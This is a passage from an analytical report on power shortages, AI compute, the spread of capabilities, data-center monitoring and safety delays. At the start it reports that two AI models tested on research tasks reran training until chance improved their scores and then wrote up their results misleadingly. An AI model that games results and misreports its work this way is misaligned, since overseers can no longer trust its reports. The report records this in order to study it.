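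Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. Sol achieved 35 percent of it on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. At equal training time, and without the gains from lucky repeat runs, Sol achieved 15 percent. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and both wrote up their results misleadingly.

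Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorized the published method. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt after several failed experiments. Because neither fully solved the task, Owen and Bye conclude that the models not only lack original ideas but also struggle to carry ideas out.

Epoch AI gave the first two models the same compute budget, so the test can't measure how much compute matters. But a model that uses scarce chip-hours on useless repeats is probably limited more by poor judgment than by a lack of chips, so more electricity would do little to help it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also identifies creativity and judgment as current weaknesses, and suggests that compute could become the next bottleneck if models overcame them. Compute may therefore matter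 more as models get better at research, and evidence from 2026 could make a future power shortage look less serious than it would be.

### The experiment that would decide it

Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure σ. A good trial would vary labor and compute separately, which no company's ordinary growth does. Researchers could randomly assign many teams to four groups. The first group would get a small amount of AI labor and a small compute budget, the second a hundred times as much labor, the third a hundred times as much compute, and the fourth a hundred times as much of both. The table shows the research effort the formula predicts for each group.

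| Group | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small budgets | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 times the AI labor | 2 | 10 | 35 |
| 100 times the compute | 2 | 10 | 35 |
| 100 times both | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The test would multiply the gains of the two middle groups and compare the product with the gain from raising both inputs. Labor and compute are complements if the gain from raising both is larger than the product, and substitutes if it is smaller. The comparison would still work if large teams duplicated each other's work, as long as the duplication reduced every group's results according to the same rule.

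The budgets need to differ by about a hundredfold because a smaller difference would make it hard to tell values of σ apart. With ten times the labor, the gain would be 2.8-fold if σ is 0.83 and 3.2-fold if σ is 1, and chance variation could easily hide that difference. Teams would also need enough time to reorganize their work around their most plentiful input. Otherwise the trial would measure only the short-run elasticity, which Davidson expects to be lower.

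The teams' compute would be affordable. If the budgets were 300 and 30,000 chip-hours, Epoch AI's test would fall in the middle of the range, and the larger budget would cost about $72,000 at the $2.40 hourly rental price used earlier. The expensive step would be testing the winning methods in much larger training runs. Without those runs, nobody would know whether the teams with little compute had found methods that work at the frontier or only ones that help small models.

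The leading AI companies are best placed to run such a trial because they have the chips and the strongest AI researchers. They also have a reason to keep the result private, since a reliable guide to dividing a budget between AI labor and experiments would help other developers move faster. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to remove confidential information that could have the same effect.

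## Whether progress through efficiency spreads dangerous capabilities faster

Developers who can't get more electricity have a strong reason to use their chips more efficiently. If they succeed, a capability that first required a gigawatt site will later require a much smaller one, and many more companies, governments and criminals could reach it. A power shortage might then slow the development of the most advanced models but speed up the spread of slightly older ones, including models that can break into computer systems or help design biological weapons.

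### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that training a model to a given level of performance costs less each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model each year, so the leaders move ahead as others catch up.

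Both effects follow from one relationship:

*performance = f(operations per dollar × dollars spent)*

Better chips raise the number of operations per dollar, and better algorithms improve *f*, which turns operations into performance. In a power shortage, the relevant measure is operations per megawatt instead of per dollar, and it grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a "Capability X" that no one can yet afford to train. As efficiency improves, a company with a very large budget can train it first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the large company has developed capabilities well beyond X. Dangerous capabilities would therefore usually appear first at the largest developers and spread from there.

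The leaders could use their head start for defense, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where even a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one designed. The head start also shrinks when better performance stops being useful, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits.

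Leading AI developers have so far extended their advantage by spending more as well as by using better methods. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. A limit on electricity would make such increases in spending much harder.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives a reason to think that a halt in compute growth would hurt the leading developers most. It analyzed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best ones to training compute. Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier. The compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. Without compute growth, the frontier might slow sharply while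 others kept catching up, which would leave defenders with less of a lead.

### How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

Published rates of efficiency progress range from about 3 to 60 times a year, largely because the studies measure different things. The lowest comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. They counted only gains in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and left out later stages such as reinforcement learning.

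*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) reports the highest rates. It groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks and tracks the least training compute that had reached each score. That amount fell 16-fold a year at the median and almost 60-fold in a weighted average. Catching up is easier than leading because followers know that a capability is possible and can train on text generated by the leader's model. Because these rates measure catching up, they are directly relevant to how capabilities spread, but they don't show how fast the frontier would advance without more compute.

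These estimates are also very uncertain. Results for single score levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and one unusually wasteful or efficient model can change a trend line. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks. Scher guessed 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 200-fold. A critic who called the method unreliable still forecast a fall of about 13-fold for one score level in the year to September 2026.

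Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that training efficiency improves 10-fold a year across all stages of training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. It suggests that much of the gain comes from better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. A small developer might find such data harder to reproduce than a published algorithm.

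Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of using a trained model to reach a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition also contributed. Meanwhile, the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends are broadly what we would expect from the access and performance effects. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, far faster than the halving that Zhu found for the market as a whole.

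### From a gigawatt to ten megawatts

Suppose a capability first needs a one-gigawatt site. A 10-megawatt site has a hundredth of the power, so it can reach the same capability after:

*years = ln 100 ÷ ln (yearly fall in the power needed)*

If the small site keeps its original chips, only better software reduces the power it needs. If it replaces the chips regularly, the software gain is multiplied by the 1.4-fold yearly gain from hardware.

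| Yearly software gain | Basis | Time with the same chips | Time with new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | software slows in proportion to compute under a fixed ceiling | 11 years | 6.2 years |
| 3× | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 16× | catching up, 2023–2025, median | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 60× | catching up, 2023–2025, weighted average | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

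A 10-megawatt site holds about 5,700 H100s. Renting that many chips costs about $10 million a month at the price used earlier, compared with almost $1 billion for a gigawatt site. Most governments and many medium-sized companies could pay for the smaller site.

A shortage wouldn't necessarily shorten these times. Small developers normally add chips as well as improve their software. If their compute grew 2.6-fold a year and their software improved threefold, they would close a hundredfold gap in 2.2 years. If a fixed power ceiling also stopped them from expanding, closing the gap would take 3.2 years. Software would then have to improve 5.6-fold a year, instead of threefold, for the capability to spread as fast as it would without the ceiling.

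The shortage might not constrain small developers, since 10 megawatts is much easier to find than a gigawatt. They would then still catch up about 2.2 years after the leaders reached a capability, but the leaders would have reached it later than without a shortage. A shortage would therefore make dangerous capabilities widely available sooner only if it made efficiency improve faster.

### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

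DeepSeek is the usual example of scarcity leading to efficiency. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model used a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch AI suggests that developers with little compute are more willing to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, because a failed large training run costs a richer company more.

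But Epoch AI doubts that developers with less compute innovate faster overall. OpenAI and Google had plenty of compute, and they produced the modern language model, the first reasoning models and the research on how performance improves with scale. A power ceiling would also limit experiments. If that slowed software progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, as the Whitfill model implies, the capability would take more than six years to come within reach of a 10-megawatt site, even with regular chip upgrades.

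Josephson's point that some gains appear only at large scale matters here too. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern techniques from small models one at a time and found that together these techniques explained less than a tenfold gain. Other techniques described in the literature explained less than another tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from the transformer. By Epoch AI's reading of their results, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as the older design it replaced at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

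This means some of what looks like steady software progress came from growing compute, and would fade if compute stopped growing. The evidence is limited because the researchers ran their experiments at or below about 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated to 10²³.

A 10-megawatt site could still benefit from gains that depend on scale, so that dependence would offer little protection. At a third of its rated speed, the site could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, hundreds of times the largest scale in that extrapolation. Individuals with a few chips would miss out on these gains, but a company or government with thousands could use them.

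### Secret methods, copied models and published weights

Companies can slow the spread of their methods by keeping them secret. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers do, which suggests that private knowledge matters.

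Secrets tend to last months, however. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes a cycle in which a leading company makes an advance, others work out how, and the gap closes until the next advance.

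Followers can also copy abilities without learning the method. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad, near-frontier abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Smaller copies lose more of the original's ability. The model R1 scored 80 percent on a mathematics competition, while a copy distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent.

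A power shortage would hardly restrict distillation, because generating the outputs to train on takes little compute. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. By Epoch AI's earlier estimate, the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate that many in between five seconds and three and a half minutes. Developers could do more to prevent copying by reserving their best models for selected customers, and a shortage might lead them to do this if they had too little compute to serve everyone.

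Publishing a model's weights spreads its capabilities fastest, because users don't have to train anything. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap doesn't always shrink. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the closed models' lead at 3.3 percent in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models able to run on one consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the frontier.

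The gap in dangerous abilities may be larger than general benchmarks suggest. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was still six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivaled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. The release suggests that a one-year lead would be hard to keep, though it doesn't prove that Moonshot had caught up in hacking.

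Efficiency still affects how soon a developer willing to publish an open model can train one. Once the model is published, the power needed to train it no longer keeps any dangerous capabilities from spreading, because a single rack of chips can run the model for hundreds of users.

### What happens to compute thresholds

Some proposed safety rules would apply only to models whose training uses more than a set number of operations. This is an easy way to identify the developers most likely to discover new dangers, but the number of operations becomes a less reliable guide to danger as efficiency improves. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ after about two years if the requirement fell threefold a year, or after ten months if it fell 16-fold a year.

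A regulator could keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capability. If efficiency improved 16-fold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.5 × 10²¹ within four years. That is far below the roughly 10²³ operations used for GPT-3, so the rule would cover a huge number of harmless models.

A shortage would cause a different problem for thresholds set above today's largest training runs. Suppose a regulator set the threshold ten times higher, expecting the next generation of models to cross it. Under a fixed power ceiling, compute would take 6.8 years to grow tenfold instead of 2.4. But if software kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow tenfold in 1.6 years. Developers could then train the models the regulator was worried about without crossing the threshold.

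Distillation creates another gap in compute thresholds. Epoch AI notes that the usual count of a distilled model's training compute omits the larger model that produced its training data. A distilled model could therefore fall under a threshold even though its abilities came from a model well above it.

Rules for large sites similarly cover less as efficiency improves. Texas's grid conditions start at 75 megawatts. If a safety rule used the same threshold, a capability that first needed a gigawatt would fall below it after 2.4 years with efficiency improving threefold a year, or after 11 months with efficiency improving 16-fold a year, even without better chips.

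Such rules would still cover the companies that discover a capability first. Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time," and that governments should use the time to test models, share information about what they can do, and prepare defenses. They also want governments to be ready to restrict the spread of capabilities that strongly favor attackers. Governments might have one to four years for this if others had to retrain the model on a 10-megawatt site, but could have only a few months if the weights were published. A compute threshold would therefore do more good if developers who crossed it also had to test for dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights.

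## How much warning power plants and grid connections give

A government that wants to test new models or prepare defenses needs to know when the hardware for them will be ready. Developers have to arrange power before they can run more chips, but the earliest signs of these plans are too unreliable for outsiders to count on seeing the largest AI systems coming years ahead. Construction is a more reliable sign, but it comes later, usually a year or more before a site reaches a gigawatt. A developer that reuses an old building and brings its own turbines can start its first chips within eight months.

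### The signals in order

A developer typically buys land, asks the utility for a connection, gets air permits for turbines or backup generators, and orders equipment. It then clears the ground, puts up the buildings, installs cooling equipment and switches on the power. The table shows roughly how much warning each signal gives before the first chips run.

| Signal | Notice before first operation | Who can see it |
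|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | four years or more in slow cases | buyer, seller, anyone who checks land records |
| Grid connection request | 2.5–5 years, up to 10 in some cities | utility and grid operator |
| Air permit | about a year | state agency, anyone who searches its files |
| Equipment order | 1–2 years for small turbines, longer for large ones | buyer and manufacturer |
| Ground clearing | 8–16 months | anyone with satellite images |
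| Cooling equipment | 6 weeks to 4 months | anyone with high-resolution images |
| Energizing | little or none | utility and site operator |

The figures for land and the slowest grid connections come from Knuhtsen and colleagues, and the figure for permits comes from Latitude Media (2026). The figures for ground clearing and cooling equipment are based on only two sites, Abilene in Texas and Colossus 2 in Memphis.

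The first signs of a data center project are hard for outsiders to use. Developers can buy land through shell companies, and many ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Permits are public, but they can understate a project's size. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* found that at least 38 Texas data centers had obtained minor air permits for on-site power since 2024. These permits require no public notice, and some developers later applied for much larger plants. In Memphis, xAI's permits covered 15 temporary turbines, but an aerial photograph showed 35 in the spring of 2025.

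Anyone can follow construction by satellite once the ground is cleared. European satellites provide free images every few days, sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Commercial images cost between $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At a resolution of 50 centimeters, an analyst can identify generators, substations and cooling towers.

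These images can also be used to check company announcements. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna said the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that workers hadn't finished laying the foundations. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026.

### Abilene from first signal to full power

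OpenAI's site in Abilene shows how the signals appear in practice. The dates for construction and operation come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Date | Event | Time before first operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The developer Lancium gets approval for a campus meant for cryptocurrency mining | about 4 years |
| End of 2022 | Lancium breaks ground | almost 3 years |
| May 2024 | Clearing begins for the first two AI buildings | 16 months |
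| July 2024 | Crusoe, which is building the data center, announces it | 14 months |
| August 2024 | Crusoe applies for an air permit for a 360 MW gas plant | 13 months |
| December 2024 | Crusoe orders its first ten turbines | 9 months |
| June 2025 | Cooling units are in place at the first building | 3 months |
| September 2025 | The first building runs, with 103 MW of computing equipment | – |
| November 2026 | All eight buildings run, with 824 MW | – |

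The oldest signal, Lancium's development of the site, was misleading. Data Center Dynamics reports that Lancium had long been developing it for cryptocurrency mining, so someone watching in 2021 would have had no reason to expect an AI data center. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the state approved the air permit in six days, which gave local residents little chance to react. Crusoe had also begun clearing land before it applied for the permit or ordered the turbines, so neither step gave earlier warning than the clearing did.

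The company's own announcement, Crusoe (2024), was the most useful signal. It gave the initial size, 200 MW, and the planned size, 1.2 GW, more than two years before the eight buildings were finished. The details were less reliable. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists March 2026 as the completion date for the third building, but Epoch AI estimates that it began running in late May. OpenAI also planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW and then withdrew, and Microsoft took the neighboring 900 MW instead, so an observer could have predicted the amount of hardware well and still been wrong about who would use it.

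### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

Epoch AI runs the most detailed public database of AI data centers. It finds sites through news, company statements and other databases, and confirms them by looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Cooling equipment is the best guide to size, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the site has to remove. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation is:

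*power for computing equipment = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, it counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat. The towers' water flow, as listed in a permit, converts to about 212 MW.

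Epoch AI then works out what chips the power could run. If a company has disclosed its chips, as SpaceXAI has for Colossus 2, Epoch AI uses that information. Otherwise it assumes the site uses the chips its owner was buying about three months earlier.

Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, however, it first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. At Abilene, it counted four buildings as operating, but two of them probably weren't in use yet, although they looked finished from above. After Oracle wrote in April 2026 that only 200 MW was running, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) cut its estimate of the site's total power from 0.6 GW to 0.3 GW. Epoch AI's method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because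 they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

The database is also incomplete. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. By December 3 the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the missing compute is probably at sites below 100 MW. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so its figures are better evidence about the largest individual data centers than about the world total.

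### How well outsiders have predicted the largest sites

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) found that large American sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total power, including cooling. It also forecast when five sites would reach 1 GW. The table compares those forecasts with later estimates.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | What happened |
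|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026, according to Cleanview |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | between April and mid-June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | still below 1 GW in late November |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | still below 1 GW in late November |
| Abilene | July 2026 | about November 2026 |

For the two sites still below 1 GW, this assumes that cooling and other overheads add at most 40 percent to the power for computing equipment. All five sites were late, but three of them by only about two to four months. A government could have learned from the forecasts which companies were about to have a gigawatt, though most of the sites were already well under construction when Epoch AI made the forecasts.

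In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed every known project that could set a record and projected that no other site would clearly exceed Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected Google's Goodnight site to reach about 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027 and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. This amounts to more than a year's notice of a pause in the growth of the largest sites. But SpaceXAI can still enlarge Colossus 2, which Epoch AI expects to grow from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June 2026 to about 1.8 million in early 2027.

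Colossus 2 also shows how short the notice can be. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, began clearing land beside an existing building at the end of February 2025. By October 19, the site had about 110,000 chips running on gas turbines. It reached 946 MW of computing equipment in June 2026, less than 16 months after clearing began. A government that relied on grid requests for warning could have missed much of this, because the turbines didn't have to wait for a grid connection.

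### Requests that never become data centers

Requests for grid connections give the longest notice of any signal that regulators routinely collect, but most never result in a connection. Stanciuc (2026), in *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests*, puts the national total at more than 700 GW, ten times what data centers use now. Knuhtsen and colleagues put it at over 1,000 GW. Of the roughly 410 GW that large customers had requested in Texas as of April 2026, they classed 311 GW as phantom demand. Developers also hold land in several places and drop the sites they don't need, so one planned data center can appear in more than one queue.

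Even power companies that would gain from the demand doubt these numbers. James Burke, who runs the power company Vistra, blamed speculation by developers for overstated queues, "especially in ERCOT," the Texas grid (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*).

Regulators can make the queue more informative by making it harder to enter. Texas's SB 6 requires developers to show that they control their site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative requests have slowed since. The governor has also ordered an audit of the queue, and projects that don't disclose their owners and finances could lose access to the grid, according to Patel (2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). A list of owners would help anyone tracking who is about to get more compute, although Texas ordered the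 audit for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

Announced opening dates are unreliable too. By the Bloomberg count mentioned earlier, only a third of the 12 GW due to open in the United States in 2026 was under construction. Large sites usually take 12 to 18 months to build, so much of that capacity could no longer open on time. Futurism's *Cancel Culture* (2026) reports that the figures came from Sightline Climate, which also found that only 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW due in 2027 was under construction.

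Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that Sightline counted announcements that weren't credible and missed much of the real construction. They say the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 GW. Their forecast of what such companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. They take a project more seriously once it has at least two of land, a power source and permits. They have a commercial interest in defending the forecasts they sell, but their argument fits Epoch AI's experience. Observers who follow construction can get dates wrong by months, but they are less likely than those who count announcements to be wrong about whether a site will exist.

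Careful tracking still leaves uncertainty. In June 2026 Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their date for first power at Project Jupiter in New Mexico to 2029, while the SemiAnalysis estimate given earlier is that gas will arrive there in spring 2027.

### What a regulator or another country could learn

Power gives an approximate upper limit on the compute at a site. Suppose Hyperion reaches 3.7 million H100-equivalents and Meta uses all of them for one training run of 100 days, at a third of their rated speed:

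*3.7 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × ⅓ × 8.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁸ operations*

That is about 200 times the compute of a recent leading model. A regulator could use this figure to decide which companies to talk to before 2028. It is not a forecast of what Meta will train, and a company could exceed it by linking several sites or installing better chips.

Observers also can't tell from a building whether it is used to train models or serve them, but its electricity use offers a clue. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes how training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while demand from users rises and falls over the day and the week. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests ways to recognize training from power meter readings, but only on simulated data. Training would be harder to recognize at a site that also serves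 users at the same time. A utility could give the meter data to its own government, but a foreign government would probably need the host country's cooperation.

Another country would therefore have to rely mainly on satellites and sales records, which work well for large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. But if software improves 3- to 10-fold a year, a capability that first needs a gigawatt would need only 10 MW about two to four years later, as calculated in the previous section. Satellites could show where a dangerous capability is likely to appear first, but would become much less useful as it spread to smaller sites.

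Chip records can fill some of the gap. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to particular companies. About 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. A determined government could also power its chips without the civilian grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and notes that some naval reactors produce that much.

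Compute can pass from one company to another without any construction. Anthropic gained all of Colossus 1 by signing a contract, and such agreements are often secret. A developer can also move chips from serving customers to training without changing the site's total power.

These signals also would not warn of a software advance on existing chips. If training efficiency improves 3- to 10-fold a year, then after two years the same site could do the work of a site 9 to 100 times its size. That range is much wider than the error in Epoch AI's power estimates. A regulator would have to learn about such an advance from the developer, its staff or tests of its models.

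## Whether time gained from a shortage would make AI safer

A power shortage could delay dangerous AI by two years without making it less dangerous. The extra time would help only if people used it to finish work that would otherwise come too late, such as a way to control the AI or a law on who may use it.

### What people could do with the time

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI companies, including his own Anthropic, should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote his view that even "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. The delay in the late-power case, about 1.3 years, would fall within that range.

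Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, could use the time to test their methods before anyone depended on them. Developers could also improve their security. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that American AI companies can't yet keep out a determined state's hackers, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. If companies improved their security quickly while AI progress slowed, the United States might end up with a larger lead over China.

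Legislators also need time. The 16 months gained from a delay in power supply would be slightly shorter than the 18-month wait before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that developers may have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

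A shortage would also slow the growth in the number of AI agents people must supervise. At present rates, the world's capacity to run agents would grow about 21-fold in two years, compared with sixfold under a fixed power ceiling. If a company's agents grew at these rates while its supervisory staff doubled, each supervisor would have three times as many agents with the ceiling and more than ten times as many without it.

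People disagree about how much time would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By that standard, a shortage lasting a year or two would be far too brief, though it could still lower the risk somewhat.

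### Why the time might do little good

Safety work also needs chips, because some safety experiments take a lot of computing, as does monitoring AI agents. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 4 percent of its compute for research that doesn't advance capabilities, such as safety research. After two years under a fixed power ceiling, the company would have 29 percent of the compute it would have had if the present trend had continued. To do as much safety research as it would have done without the shortage, it would have to raise that share from 4 to 14 percent while its customers and other researchers were also short of chips.

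Governments could require companies to reserve a minimum share of their compute for safety research. AI Futures Project suggests starting at about 5 percent and later raising the share to 25 percent. Companies would have to publish the results, so they would gain little by passing off capabilities research as safety work.

The value of a delay also depends on when it comes. AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when the risks are greatest and researchers can use smarter AI systems to help with alignment. It finds that limiting research to a constant percentage of compute would gain time mostly at lower levels of capability. A power shortage would probably also gain time mostly at those levels, because it slows research most while people still do most of the work.

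Time gained from a shortage could be more valuable in the bumpy takeoff described earlier, because researchers would already have very capable AI to study while they waited for the hardware needed for further progress. Delays before then also have some value, because less capable models leave competitors with less to steal or copy while protection against theft is weak.

Competitors might also use the time to catch up. AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead over China is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress relies on American models and discoveries. A shortage would not halt American research, so catching up would probably take longer.

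Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times China's AI compute. The argument is weaker for a power shortage, which would shrink that advantage if it affected only the United States. American companies would then have less room to slow down later, when caution might matter more.

### What happens when the power arrives

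The end of a shortage could bring a sudden jump in capability. Suppose power is capped for three years while algorithms improve tenfold and developers keep buying chips, storing the ones they can't run. Then all the missing power arrives at once. The table compares this with steady growth, in which each year compute grows 2.6-fold and algorithms improve threefold.

| | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute |
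|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| Three years later, before the power arrives | 2.7× | 10× | 27× |
| Just after the power arrives | 17.6× | 10× | 176× |
| Three years of steady growth | 17.6× | 27× | 475× |

Effective compute would jump 6.4-fold at once, an increase that takes about 11 months on the steady path. This would cut AI's lag behind that path from about 17 months to six. Developers would still need months to train new models, but they might skip the intermediate models that safety researchers could have studied.

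During a shortage, developers would use each algorithmic improvement on the chips they had, so the tenfold gain in algorithms is not part of the jump. Under a limit on how well new models may predict text, however, companies would keep finding better algorithms without using them, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. If a complete training ban lasted three years while algorithms improved tenfold and companies kept adding chips, the effective compute available for the next model would jump 176-fold when the ban ended.

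Three years' worth of power is unlikely to arrive all at once. Turbine makers fill their orders over several years, and grid operators connect sites one by one. Few companies would store chips for three years while better ones came on the market. If the missing power arrived evenly over four years, on top of normal growth, effective compute would grow about 12-fold a year instead of 7.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, progress would be roughly a quarter faster than usual, without a sudden jump. If power only returned to its old growth rate, compute would not catch up.

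Developers also couldn't go back and run the experiments they had missed. In the example, algorithms have improved tenfold by the end of the shortage, compared with 27-fold on the steady path. If the research equation used earlier is right, developers would make up part of the loss, because software would improve faster once they had more compute for experiments. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained earlier.

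### Anthropic's six-week delay

Companies can also choose to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping AI development but thinks the industry has to slow down enough to manage the risks. He also announced there that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

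In the AI Futures Project's model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

The effect is so small largely because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep looking for better algorithms during the six weeks and use them in the January training run. They can also use the chips reserved for pretraining on other work, and existing AI systems can still help them.

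Anthropic can also improve models it has already pretrained. Larsen and colleagues think later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, reaching the next dangerous capability may not require the delayed pretraining run.

A short wait has more effect if a company repeats it with every new model. Anthropic is experimenting with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects that doing this throughout takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock used the same project's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. The delay is limited because researchers would keep using the previous model, which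 would be only slightly less capable.

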